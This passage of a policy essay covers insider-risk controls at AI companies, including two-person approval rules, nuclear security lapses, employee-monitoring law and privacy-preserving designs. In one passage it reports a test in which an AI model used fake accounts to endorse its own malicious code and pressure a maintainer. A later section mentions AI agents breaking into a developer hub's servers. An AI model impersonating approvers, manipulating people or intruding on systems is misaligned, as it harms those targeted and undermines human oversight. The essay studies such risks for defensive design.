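An approver at an AI company is in a similar position if the screen shows only the requester's own explanation. To check independently, the approver would need to look up the project, confirm that the engineer works on it and see whether the task needs the full weights. If the company sends each approver 30 routine requests a day, approvers will probably stop making these checks.

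### Pairs who take bribes or lie

A two-person rule also has to work when one person wants to break the rules, unlike nurses, who want to give the right dose. Many organizations require two officials to sign off on decisions because they hope two people are harder to corrupt than one. In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Jan Schickora had some participants play officials who could accept bribes, deciding either alone or in pairs. Corruption was higher when pairs decided. Partners' messages to each other suggested that talking about profit reduced their concern for the people the bribes would hurt.

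Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found in 2015 that pairs lie together. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The partner saw the report, rolled another die and reported its number. If the two reports matched, both players earned money, and more for higher numbers. Honest pairs would match about 17 percent of the time, but the pairs in the experiment reported matches about 82 percent of the time. People who played both parts alone cheated less, reporting matches about 55 percent of the time.

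Pairs lied less when one partner had little or nothing to gain from lying. A company could apply this by choosing approvers who don't share the requester's deadlines or bonuses. Two engineers on the same late project may both want to skip a security check, so the approver could be a security engineer from another team, who gains nothing by skipping it.

These experiments are weaker evidence about serious theft. The players risked small sums and no punishment, and nobody could prove that a particular player had lied. In Schickora's experiment the partners also had to agree, so one could persuade the other. An engineer who suggests to a colleague that they steal model weights risks prison if the colleague reports it. The results apply better to minor violations that both people find convenient.

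### Can extra guards reduce security?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make them less secure.

An added part can destroy the rest of a system. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines, which assumes that 40 percent of engine failures wreck all the other engines, for example by starting a fire. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing over some period and the aircraft can fly on one, a single-engine plane would crash 1 percent of the time, a two-engine plane about 0.8 percent and a three-engine plane about 1.2 percent. Similarly, a guard who secretly works for the attackers can undo the protection the other guards provide, and each additional hire raises the chance of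 recruiting such a guard.

For model weights, this is an argument against a long list of approvers, though not against requiring more signatures, which makes theft harder. If any two of 40 people can unlock the weights, engineers rarely have to wait, but a spy can try to recruit or impersonate any of 40 people instead of any of ten.

Sagan also expected guards to work less hard when they thought others would make up for it. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of it.

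The size of this effect matters a great deal. In Sagan's model, described by Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's chance by 0.85, or by 0.95, for every added guard. If one successful guard is enough, the site's chance of stopping the attack is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is each guard's individual chance and *n* is the number of guards:

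| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three versions, but the guards become useless when there are six of them only in Sagan's version. Bunn thinks the multiplying versions are more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, but he points out that no public data show the size of the effect. He adds that a small force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule at all. Exercises with mock attackers could supply some of the missing data, although guards who know about an exercise may shirk less.

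Overconfidence is the other danger in Sagan's account. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of its booster rocket. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would weaken the first seal. Managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle broke apart. A laboratory might make a similar error by giving many more people access to its weights because a colleague now has to approve each use.

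Norman adds that dedicated employees often bypass safeguards that slow them down, for instance by propping open a locked door. An engineer who needs an approval at midnight may ask a colleague to leave a session logged in, and both may consider this helpful.

### Minot and the missile officers

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they carried no warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana. Rowan reports that crews at both bases broke protocol throughout and that for 36 hours nobody guarded or accounted for the weapons.

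Airmen had skipped required inspections at several stages, apparently assuming that somebody else had done them. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were unarmed. This fits Sagan's warnings about shirking and shared failures. It is weaker support for his claim that extra checks can make things worse, because nobody knows whether a crew with sole responsibility would have noticed the warheads.

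The error also exposed a gap that more inspectors might not have closed. Strict nuclear procedures apply when people know they are handling a nuclear weapon, and these crews did not know. A company has the same weakness if its software requires a second approval only for files labeled "model weights". If someone exports the weights to a folder called "test results", the software may not require that approval.

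The other scandal became public in January 2014, when the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who would turn the launch keys, had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests by text message. It eventually implicated around 90 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. Investigators discovered the cheating during an unrelated drug inquiry, not through a colleague's report. Many commanders treated perfect scores as necessary for promotion, so officers who would have passed anyway had a reason to cheat.

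Cheating threatens a two-person rule because two officers who copied the same answers may both fail to recognize the same wrong act. The officers in this case probably knew the work well enough, since well over 90 percent passed when the Air Force retested missile crews across the force. Their silence is more worrying, because they depend on one another during long underground shifts and many kept the cheating secret when the rules required them to report it.

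Neither episode involved an attempt to fire a weapon, and in 2015 Rowan knew of no close call involving an unauthorized launch. This record is encouraging, but coded locks, personnel checks and perhaps how rarely anyone wants to try contributed to it along with the two-person rule.

### An AI system as the second party

A company could use an AI model as the approver. The model would not get tired after 30 requests or worry about annoying a friend, and it could check the project records every time. It would also answer in seconds. At the nurses' average of 6.4 minutes per approval, a person would need nearly three weeks of working time to give 1,000 approvals.

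But when a model is the second approver, its mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose it misses 5 percent of improper requests because it always accepts a certain kind of excuse. A thief who discovers the excuse can use it every time, whereas a thief can't know when to try a human approver who misses 5 percent because of passing distractions. Every copy of the model will probably have the same weakness, so requiring a second copy's approval adds little protection.

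Using another company's model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. In a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, two language models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both got a question wrong on one leaderboard. That doesn't measure *c* for approving requests, but it is a reason not to assume that *c* is zero. Shared errors could be the greatest problem when an AI agent makes the request and a model of the same family approves it.

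People may also defer to the model, as the radiologists reading mammograms did. An approver who sees "low risk" beside a request is primed in much the same way the nurses were. A company can reduce this by having the person decide before seeing the model's rating, and by sending disagreements to someone else. This takes more human time, which removes much of the reason for using the model.

An AI agent may try to fake the second person. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a UK government test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project from a fake account. It then endorsed the code from another fake account and sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to accept it. Human vigilance stopped the attempt. An approval system therefore has to verify that two accounts belong to two different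 people, for example with physical security keys issued in person.

### What approval costs in privacy

A two-person rule can be very intrusive for a short time. Airmen in a no-lone zone work in sight of a colleague until they finish the task or another team relieves them. The US Air Force even lets one of them use a lavatory out of sight, as long as the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is.

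Requiring approval for access to model weights collects even less information about employees. An engineer who needs the weights four times a month makes 48 requests a year, each recorded with a name, a time, a file and a reason. User activity monitoring could record every message and keystroke from the same engineer on about 250 working days a year. The approval log also gives investigators no reason to look at the thousands of employees who never ask for the weights.

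The engineer still has to explain the work to a colleague, who may gossip about it or refuse the request out of spite. A company can limit this by letting the engineer appeal to another approver chosen by the software. Approvals cannot replace all monitoring, because an engineer approved to use the weights for an hour could misuse them during that time. But the company can restrict detailed recording to that hour and to the machines that hold the weights, without monitoring the engineer's email.

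## Privacy costs, legal limits and less intrusive designs

An employer that records only what happens on the machines holding its model weights will learn little about anyone's private life. Also recording email, chat and instructions to AI agents can harm employees in several ways, even if nobody ever suspects them of wrongdoing.

The most obvious harm of monitoring is that it exposes people's private lives. In 2002 the police department of Ontario, California, read two months of pager messages from a sergeant, Jeff Quon, to find out whether officers needed a higher monthly character limit. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, which later heard the case, he had sent or received 456 messages during working hours in August, and at most 57 were about work. Some were sexually explicit. The review also exposed the people he wrote to, including his estranged wife and a colleague with whom he was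 having a relationship.

Software can also infer things that an employee never wrote down. An engineer who blocks out every Friday lunchtime may be going to a mosque or seeing a therapist, and a program that guesses either one creates a sensitive record from an ordinary calendar. The guess can harm the engineer whether or not it is right. A guess about loyalty is especially hard to rebut, because no document proves that someone is loyal.

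Errors in monitoring records can affect a person for years. If a security office writes "suspected data theft" in an engineer's file and later clears the engineer, the original note may still turn up when the engineer applies for a security clearance. The US Privacy Act lets people ask to see and correct federal records about themselves, but agencies can exempt many investigative files. Employees of private companies have no general federal right to see or correct the records their employers keep on them.

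Employers can reuse data for purposes that nobody mentioned when they collected it. Petro Guyvan, a Ukrainian employee, could use his work phone for private calls if he paid for them, and his employer was entitled to billing records to divide the cost. In 2015 it asked the phone company for 13 months of roaming records to check whether he had been abroad on days when he was supposedly at work. It also received the numbers he had been in contact with, which it didn't need. It refused to show him the data and later dismissed him for absence. In *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of his right to privacy, because the Ukrainian courts had treated the records as if they weren't personal data.

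### The 2015 theft of background investigations

Thieves can also take the files. In the largest known case, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most US federal background investigations, discovered in June 2015 that hackers had stolen its investigation records. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* reports that the theft affected 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners. A related theft of personnel records brought the total to about 22.1 million, roughly 7 percent of the US population at the time.

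The stolen files covered applicants' health, finances, criminal history and acquaintances, and some included investigators' notes from interviews. In September 2015, OPM raised its count of stolen fingerprints from about 1.1 million to 5.6 million after finding archived records that nobody had analyzed. An agency can't protect records well, or promptly tell people what was stolen, if it doesn't know what it has stored.

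US officials blamed hackers in China for stealing background-check files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Investigators had collected details of debts and foreign relatives to find people whom a foreign intelligence service might pressure. A foreign service with the files could use them to look for the same people. OPM offered credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, which help with bank fraud but not blackmail. The government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to pay $63 million, about $2.85 for each person affected, although only people with financial losses could claim.

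An AI company holds data on far fewer people, but its files could be just as useful to a spy. A list of employees ranked by insider risk, with their complaints about management, would show a foreign recruiter which engineers to approach first.

### US law

The US Constitution gives government employees more protection from their employer than it gives employees of private companies, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches restricts only the government. Even government employees have only modest protection.

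In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the search of a psychiatrist's office at a California state hospital during a misconduct inquiry. Officials took a Valentine's card, a photograph and a book of poetry, which they used to discredit a witness who had testified for him. Most of the justices agreed that he could reasonably expect privacy in his office, but they also held that a public employer can search for work-related reasons without a warrant or strong evidence of wrongdoing. Four of them proposed a test that requires the search to be reasonable both at its start and in its scope. In 1998, an appeals court upheld a jury's award to the psychiatrist.

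In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the city had a written policy that users should expect no privacy. A lieutenant had made this less clear by telling Quon that he didn't intend to audit messages if Quon paid for going over the limit. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Quon could expect privacy, but held that the search was reasonable. The city had read only two months of messages, and the officer who investigated Quon had removed those sent off duty.

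An appeals court had ruled for Quon because the city could have used a less intrusive method, such as warning him in advance or asking him to count the characters himself. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and said a reasonable search need not be the least intrusive one. This matters for monitoring software because an employer can almost always find a less intrusive setting.

In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered background checks on contract staff at a NASA laboratory, including a designer of spacecraft trajectories. The staff objected to a question about drug treatment and to open-ended questions sent to their references. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, and upheld the questions as reasonable. They gave contractors no more protection than civil servants. The government did not have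 to show that its questions were necessary or the least restrictive available, according to the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels' summary, *Supreme Court Decides National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson*.

The decision relied on the Privacy Act to keep the answers from becoming public. The advocacy group EPIC had warned the justices about security breaches and the Act's exception for "routine use", according to EPIC's *Supreme Court Affirms Right to Informational Privacy* (2011). The OPM theft came to light four years later. A legal duty not to disclose files protects people much less when the agency can't keep intruders out of them.

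Members of the armed forces have even less protection. Commanders can inspect a unit's quarters or order drug tests without suspecting anyone in particular, as long as the main purpose is readiness rather than prosecution. Users of Pentagon computers see a banner stating that their communications aren't private. But in 2006 the highest US military court held that a Marine could expect privacy from a criminal search of her emails, partly because her banner mentioned monitoring but not law enforcement. In 2008 the same court rejected a similar claim from an Air Force officer, whose banner was more explicit. Clearance holders have usually consented in writing as well, and courts seldom review a decision to revoke a clearance.

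Engineers at private AI companies depend mainly on statutes for privacy protection. Federal law restricts intercepting and reading other people's messages but allows it with consent, and it generally lets a company look at messages stored on a service it runs itself, such as its own chat server. The city in Quon's case, by contrast, had to request transcripts from an outside pager company, and the appeals court held that the pager company broke the law by handing them over.

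Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law, in force since May 2022, sets a maximum penalty of $500 for a first violation. Notice helps employees decide what to type, but these laws set almost no limit on what an employer may read after giving notice.

Newer rules concern what software does with the data. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has privacy regulations that took effect the same month and are more relevant to insider-risk software. Companies covered by the regulations must assess the risks of using software to infer traits such as reliability from systematic observation of workers. From January 2027 they must also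 give workers notice, and in some cases a way to opt out, when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment in decisions such as firing. An alert that a human investigator properly reviews probably doesn't trigger the notice and opt-out requirements.

In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

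### European law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries, including Britain, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices. The Convention binds governments, so an employee first sues the employer in the national courts. If those courts fail to protect the employee's privacy, the employee can bring a case against the country at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

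The leading case began in 2007, when a Romanian company recorded its employee Bogdan Bărbulescu's Yahoo Messenger messages for about a week. He had set up the account to answer customers, but the transcripts included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him for personal use of its equipment. A smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him in January 2016 (European Court of Human Rights, 2020). The court's Grand Chamber then ruled for him by eleven votes to six (European Court of Human Rights, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

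The European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* tells national courts to consider six questions:

1. Did the employer tell staff clearly, in advance, what kind of monitoring it might carry out?
2. How much did it monitor, for how long, and how many people saw the results? Reading messages is more intrusive than recording who wrote to whom.
3. Did it have a legitimate reason, and one strong enough to justify reading the contents?
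4. Could it have achieved its aim less intrusively?
5. What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for its stated aim?
6. What safeguards did the employee have?

The employee must also be able to ask a court to decide whether the monitoring was lawful. The fourth question differs most from US law, because the US Supreme Court refused in Quon's case to treat the existence of less intrusive alternatives as decisive.

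The European Court of Human Rights has allowed secret monitoring of employees in some cases. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket with large unexplained losses hid cameras above its checkouts without telling staff, then dismissed the employees it filmed stealing. The court found no violation. The filming lasted ten days and covered an area open to customers. Only three people saw the recordings before the employees learned of them, and the supermarket used them only to deal with the thefts. The judges also accepted that warning staff might have defeated the purpose. But they said that the "slightest suspicion" alone would not justify hidden cameras, and that people in closed offices can expect more privacy than cashiers.

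Legal scholars Barański and Mirosławski argue that the Strasbourg court increasingly treats balancing as a way of reasoning rather than a simple weighing of interests. Guyvan's case fits this description. The judges found that the Ukrainian courts had never properly examined whether his employer's search was justified, and did not decide that question themselves.

National courts have continued to apply similar principles. In 2026 the Czech Supreme Administrative Court ruled on a disciplinary case based on a public employee's electronic messages. According to danovky.cz's *SAC on limits for monitoring employees’ electronic communication*, an employer that reads messages without a specific reason, prior notice and restraint may be violating privacy instead of gathering usable evidence. ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes a Dutch case in which an employer read private WhatsApp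 messages that an employee had left open on a company laptop. The court assessed the employer's conduct under both Article 8 and EU data-protection law.

Employers must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) whether or not anyone takes them to court. They need a lawful basis for monitoring, and regulators rarely accept consent as that basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Employers may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and must delete it when that purpose ends. Employees can ask for a copy of data about them, with some exceptions. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for filming staff continuously and using software that took regular screenshots and treated pauses in typing or mouse movement as idle time.

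The EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025. It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but under the European Commission's guidelines, safety means protecting life and health, not property. A company therefore can't scan workers' faces for signs of guilt to prevent theft. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. It doesn't cover software that rates someone as resentful based on the words in a chat message, although the GDPR still applies.

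European armed forces face fewer of these rules, because the AI Act exempts military uses and the GDPR doesn't cover national security. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights still protects soldiers' private lives. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated it by questioning service members about their sexuality and discharging them for being gay.

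### Scanning every message to find a leaker

Suppose a news site reports that an AI company has postponed a model, and the company wants software to search every message its 4,000 employees sent in the past month. If each employee sent 50 messages on each of 21 working days, the software would search 4.2 million messages.

A line in the staff handbook saying that the company "may monitor its systems" would be weak notice, because it doesn't tell employees that the company might search the contents of their messages after a leak. A standing notice that says so would fix this without alerting any particular leaker. The company could cite *López Ribalda* to justify a secret search, but the supermarket in that case filmed one part of a shop for ten days, whereas this search would cover everyone's correspondence for a month.

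A leaked security key or trade secret could justify a much more intrusive search for the source than an embarrassing story about a delay. If the source was exposing wrongdoing, whistleblower law may also protect them.

The company would probably lose on whether less intrusive methods were available. Perhaps 400 employees could open the document behind the story, but only 40 did so in the week before publication, according to the access log. Searching those 40 people's outgoing messages over five working days for distinctive phrases from the document would cover about 10,000 messages, or 0.24 percent of the original total. Neither this search nor the full one would catch a leaker who used a personal phone, and the narrower search would also miss one who heard the news from a colleague.

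The full search would also reveal who is ill, looking for another job or organizing a union. If the company used any of that against an employee, it would be doing what Guyvan's employer did with his phone records. To show that it had safeguards, the company would need to have someone outside the security team approve the search terms and give employees a way to complain.

A European court would very likely find the full search disproportionate, but might accept the narrow one if the leak was serious and staff had proper notice. The company could argue that software scans the 4.2 million messages and people see only the few matches. This should help its case, since one factor is how many people see the results. But Bărbulescu's case concerned people reading transcripts, so it is unclear how much weight a court would give this argument. In the United States, a private company with a clear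 policy could probably search every message lawfully, though labor law forbids it to spy on union organizing.

### Designs that collect less

The least intrusive approach is often to monitor valuable files instead of people. Software records who opens these files, when, and where any copies go, and only the security team sees the records. A company can also add decoy files that nobody has a reason to open. Opening one is unusually strong evidence of wrongdoing, although a colleague may also open one out of curiosity.

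A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its model weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, copying them over the network would take 100 days. This control requires no information about anyone's behavior. It fails if an insider can change the limit or carry a disk out, and it does little to protect secrets that fit on one page, such as a technique that made a training run cheaper.

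Monitoring software can also replace each employee's name with a code, so that a security analyst who reviews suspicious activity does not initially see whose it is. A second office, such as the privacy team, holds the list that matches codes to names and releases a name only if it agrees that the alert justifies it. In Microsoft's software, the employer decides who can see the names, so a single office may both review alerts and control access to names.

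The main weakness of this design is that analysts can often guess the name. Suppose one in ten employees works in the Zurich office, one in 20 does chip design and one in 50 joined in the same week. A company of 5,000 would then have, on average, only 0.5 people with all three traits (5,000 ÷ 10,000), so anyone with all three is easy to pick out. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users. The second office can also start approving requests without scrutinizing them, particularly if both offices report to the same executive.

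European data protection law still applies when an employer replaces names with pseudonyms but keeps the list that links them to real names, because the data remain personal data for that employer. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that data stored under pseudonyms may not count as personal data for someone who has no realistic way to identify the people.

Researchers have worked on stronger versions of this idea for more than 20 years. In 2000 Joachim Biskup and Ulrich Flegel proposed splitting each user's identity into pieces, much as a company can split the key to its weights. Each suspicious event gives the analyst one more piece, and the analyst can read the name only after a set number of events. This prevents a manager from identifying someone on a whim. But someone who steals everything in a single act may never reach the threshold, and an innocent person with an unusual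 job may reach it quickly.

Flegel later built the method into software for Unix logs and tested whether it could keep up with the volume of entries. The test showed that the method was practical, but it did not show that the method caught insiders. There is little public evidence on how many insiders a company would miss by hiding names, or how many unfair investigations it would avoid. A company could find out by giving two groups of analysts the same planted cases and showing the names to only one group.

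Deleting monitoring records quickly limits the damage from any misuse of them, including theft. The software might record messages in full but delete them after 30 days unless investigators open a case. It would keep the log of access to model weights for several years. Investigators could then see old messages only from people already under suspicion. The design fails when someone discovers harm after the relevant messages have been deleted. In the OpenAI bugging case, a 30-day limit would have erased Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms before anyone found the recorder, but a 90-day limit would not have.

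A company also can't always keep a promise to delete records. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. Only records that a company never made or had already destroyed are safe from such an order.

Purpose limits restrict how data may be used after collection. A company can label each log with its permitted uses, such as "investigating theft of weights", and have software block a manager from using the log to count an engineer's working hours. The limit fails if the label is as broad as "security", or if executives can rewrite it after an embarrassing leak.

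To enforce these limits, the company can log every search investigators make, with the search terms and a case number, and have an independent office compare the searches with the cases. An investigator curious about a former partner could still search for that person under an unrelated open case, so the reviewers need to read the search terms, not just check for a case number. The log is itself sensitive because it lists everyone who has come under suspicion.

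### Why differential privacy can't find one insider

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. It compares two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's records. A method satisfies the limit if, for every possible result,

P(result with the person's real records) ≤ e^ε × P(result with different records)

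where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0, a person's records have no effect on the result. When it is 0.5, they can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely.

This works well for totals. Suppose 240 employees have stored passwords in shared files, and the security team wants to know whether training is reducing the number. The software adds random noise to the count before anyone sees it. With ε at 0.5 and the standard kind of noise, the published figure will be within 6 of the true count about 95 percent of the time. The team can follow the trend, but no reader can tell whether a particular engineer is among the 240. Repeated reports weaken the protection because the ε values add up. In the worst case, 52 weekly reports at 0.5 each give a total of 26, which guarantees almost no privacy.

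Differential privacy fails when the result is a flag on one person. For a monitor with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, it requires *d* ≤ e^ε × *f*. With the privacy parameter ε at 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the monitor could catch no more than 1.65 percent of thieves. Catching 90 percent would require ε to be at least 4.5, and one person's records could then make a flag 90 times as likely. A good detector must be that sensitive to one person's behavior, so a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict between detection and privacy.

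Some methods partly protect privacy. A company can use differential privacy to train a model of normal behavior on everyone's logs, so that the model reveals little about any of them, and then apply it to one person's log. This protects the people in the training data but not the person being scored. In 2016 Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a way to search a social network for targets while guaranteeing privacy only to innocent people. They tested it on networks of co-authors and film actors. Their method assumes that investigators who examine someone can learn for certain whether that person is a target, but no such test exists for disloyalty.

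### What investigators lose

Security teams object that all these designs discard evidence before anyone knows what will matter. An engineer's message about a holiday in Dubai looks irrelevant until investigators learn that the engineer met a foreign intelligence officer there. Spies may also go undetected for years. In 2021 the White House budget office told US agencies to keep most security logs readily accessible for 12 months and in storage for another 18, partly because investigators often need to work out, long after a breach, how the intruder got in.

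Deleting employees' messages early could make leaks of ideas harder to investigate. If a researcher describes a training method to a competitor in ordinary words, the file log may show nothing, and the messages may be the only evidence. Messages are much less important for investigating theft of model weights, because the most useful records are of file access, large transfers and connected devices. Those records reveal comparatively little about anyone's private life, so a company could keep them for years and still delete most conversations after a few weeks.

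Some companies may prefer to keep everything, encrypt it and require two offices to unlock it. This preserves the evidence, but a thief could still steal both keys, a court could order the archive opened, or a new chief executive could change the rules. The archive is also a security risk because years of messages between AI researchers would contain many of the secrets that the monitoring is supposed to protect. Deleting old messages reduces both what a spy could steal and what an investigator could find.

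## Effects on dissent, safety reports and medical care

Employees who know that their company stores every message may stop writing some of them. The company loses little if they stop gossiping about salaries, but it may release a dangerous model if they stop warning each other that a safety test is faulty.

The chilling effect of monitoring is likely to be strongest when the rules are vague, when staff have seen somebody punished for breaking them, and when they don't know how much the monitor sees. An engineer who knows that the company forbids sending model weights outside can obey that rule and still talk freely about everything else. If the rule forbids "mishandling sensitive information", the engineer has to guess what counts, and saying nothing is the safest choice.

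Staying silent about a safety problem can seem sensible even when punishment is unlikely. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even a 1 percent chance of losing that much equity is an expected loss of about $20,000, while the benefit of a safety warning goes mostly to other people.

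People's statements that they are afraid are only a starting point, because a frightened employee may still report every problem, and someone who has stopped raising concerns may not say so. Better evidence comes from counting what people do, such as how many safety concerns they file or how often they talk to outside auditors, and comparing the counts with those of a similar team or company.

The numbers will often be small. If staff normally file 100 safety reports a year, or about eight a month, a month with five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in six, so one such month would not prove that anything had changed. A drop to 30 reports over six months, from the usual 50, would be unlikely to happen by chance, but it might mean that there were fewer problems to report.

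A company can look for concerns that staff didn't report by examining problems that came to light later and asking who knew and kept quiet. The Air Force inspector general did roughly this after the Teixeira leak. A company can also survey staff without learning any individual's answer. Half the staff see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus "I kept a safety concern to myself this year", and everyone reports only how many are true. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20 percent of staff kept a concern to themselves.

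### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR, which was investigating how, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The company's inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article in September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, security staff next called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had exchanged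 disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR had hired Greenblatt to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, so Korbak had a work reason to be in touch with him.

OpenAI said on the day of the dismissals that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan reports. It did not publicly describe the information or the conduct. The more specific allegations come from the press and from the researchers, who answered them in an open letter of October 8 to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI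 safe on its own*:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that he tried to follow policies the company was still writing.
- Balesni was seeking agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning visible. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
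- Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being The Information's source and say the article damaged their own work. Greenblatt denies receiving sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni, or passing any to The Information.

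These accounts come from people with an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of the details would be easy to check because Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have left records. The disappearing messages are harder to judge because they make it difficult for OpenAI to prove a leak and equally difficult for the researchers to disprove one. An employer could reasonably object to such messages in a sensitive investigation even if nothing leaked. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

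It is still unclear which information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, whether a written rule barred Signal at the time, and whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs. No one has reported that automated monitoring played a part. The published accounts describe security staff asking to look at phones, and nothing connects the case to OpenAI's leak-hunting tool.

Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that the handling of their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They didn't measure this, but the conditions for a chilling effect are present. The penalty was sudden and public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. The rule is also vague to anyone who hasn't seen the evidence, and the letter's writers say that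 "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

Some OpenAI employees spoke out despite earlier fears. The company dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024. That August, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024). Yet 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition asking for help to slow AI development, though signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than sending a warning alone. If only 100 of them signed a similar petition now, that would suggest a chilling effect, but some might have changed their minds.

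### Measured self-censorship

The best-known measurement of a chilling effect comes from Wikipedia traffic. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, examined monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. In a 2016 paper he reported that views fell suddenly, by roughly 20 to 30 percent depending on the calculation. Views had been rising before the disclosures and kept falling after them.

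Interest in terrorism follows the news, so some decline would have been normal by the summer of 2013, after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. News about Gaza affected the article on Hamas so much that Penney also ran the analysis without it. His view counts left out mobile devices at a time when many readers were switching to phones. Penney partly addressed these problems by checking articles on less sensitive subjects, which did not show the same fall. The switch to phones should have reduced views of those articles as well, so the comparison helps rule it out as the cause. It does not rule out fading interest in terrorism, because that would have affected only the terrorism articles.

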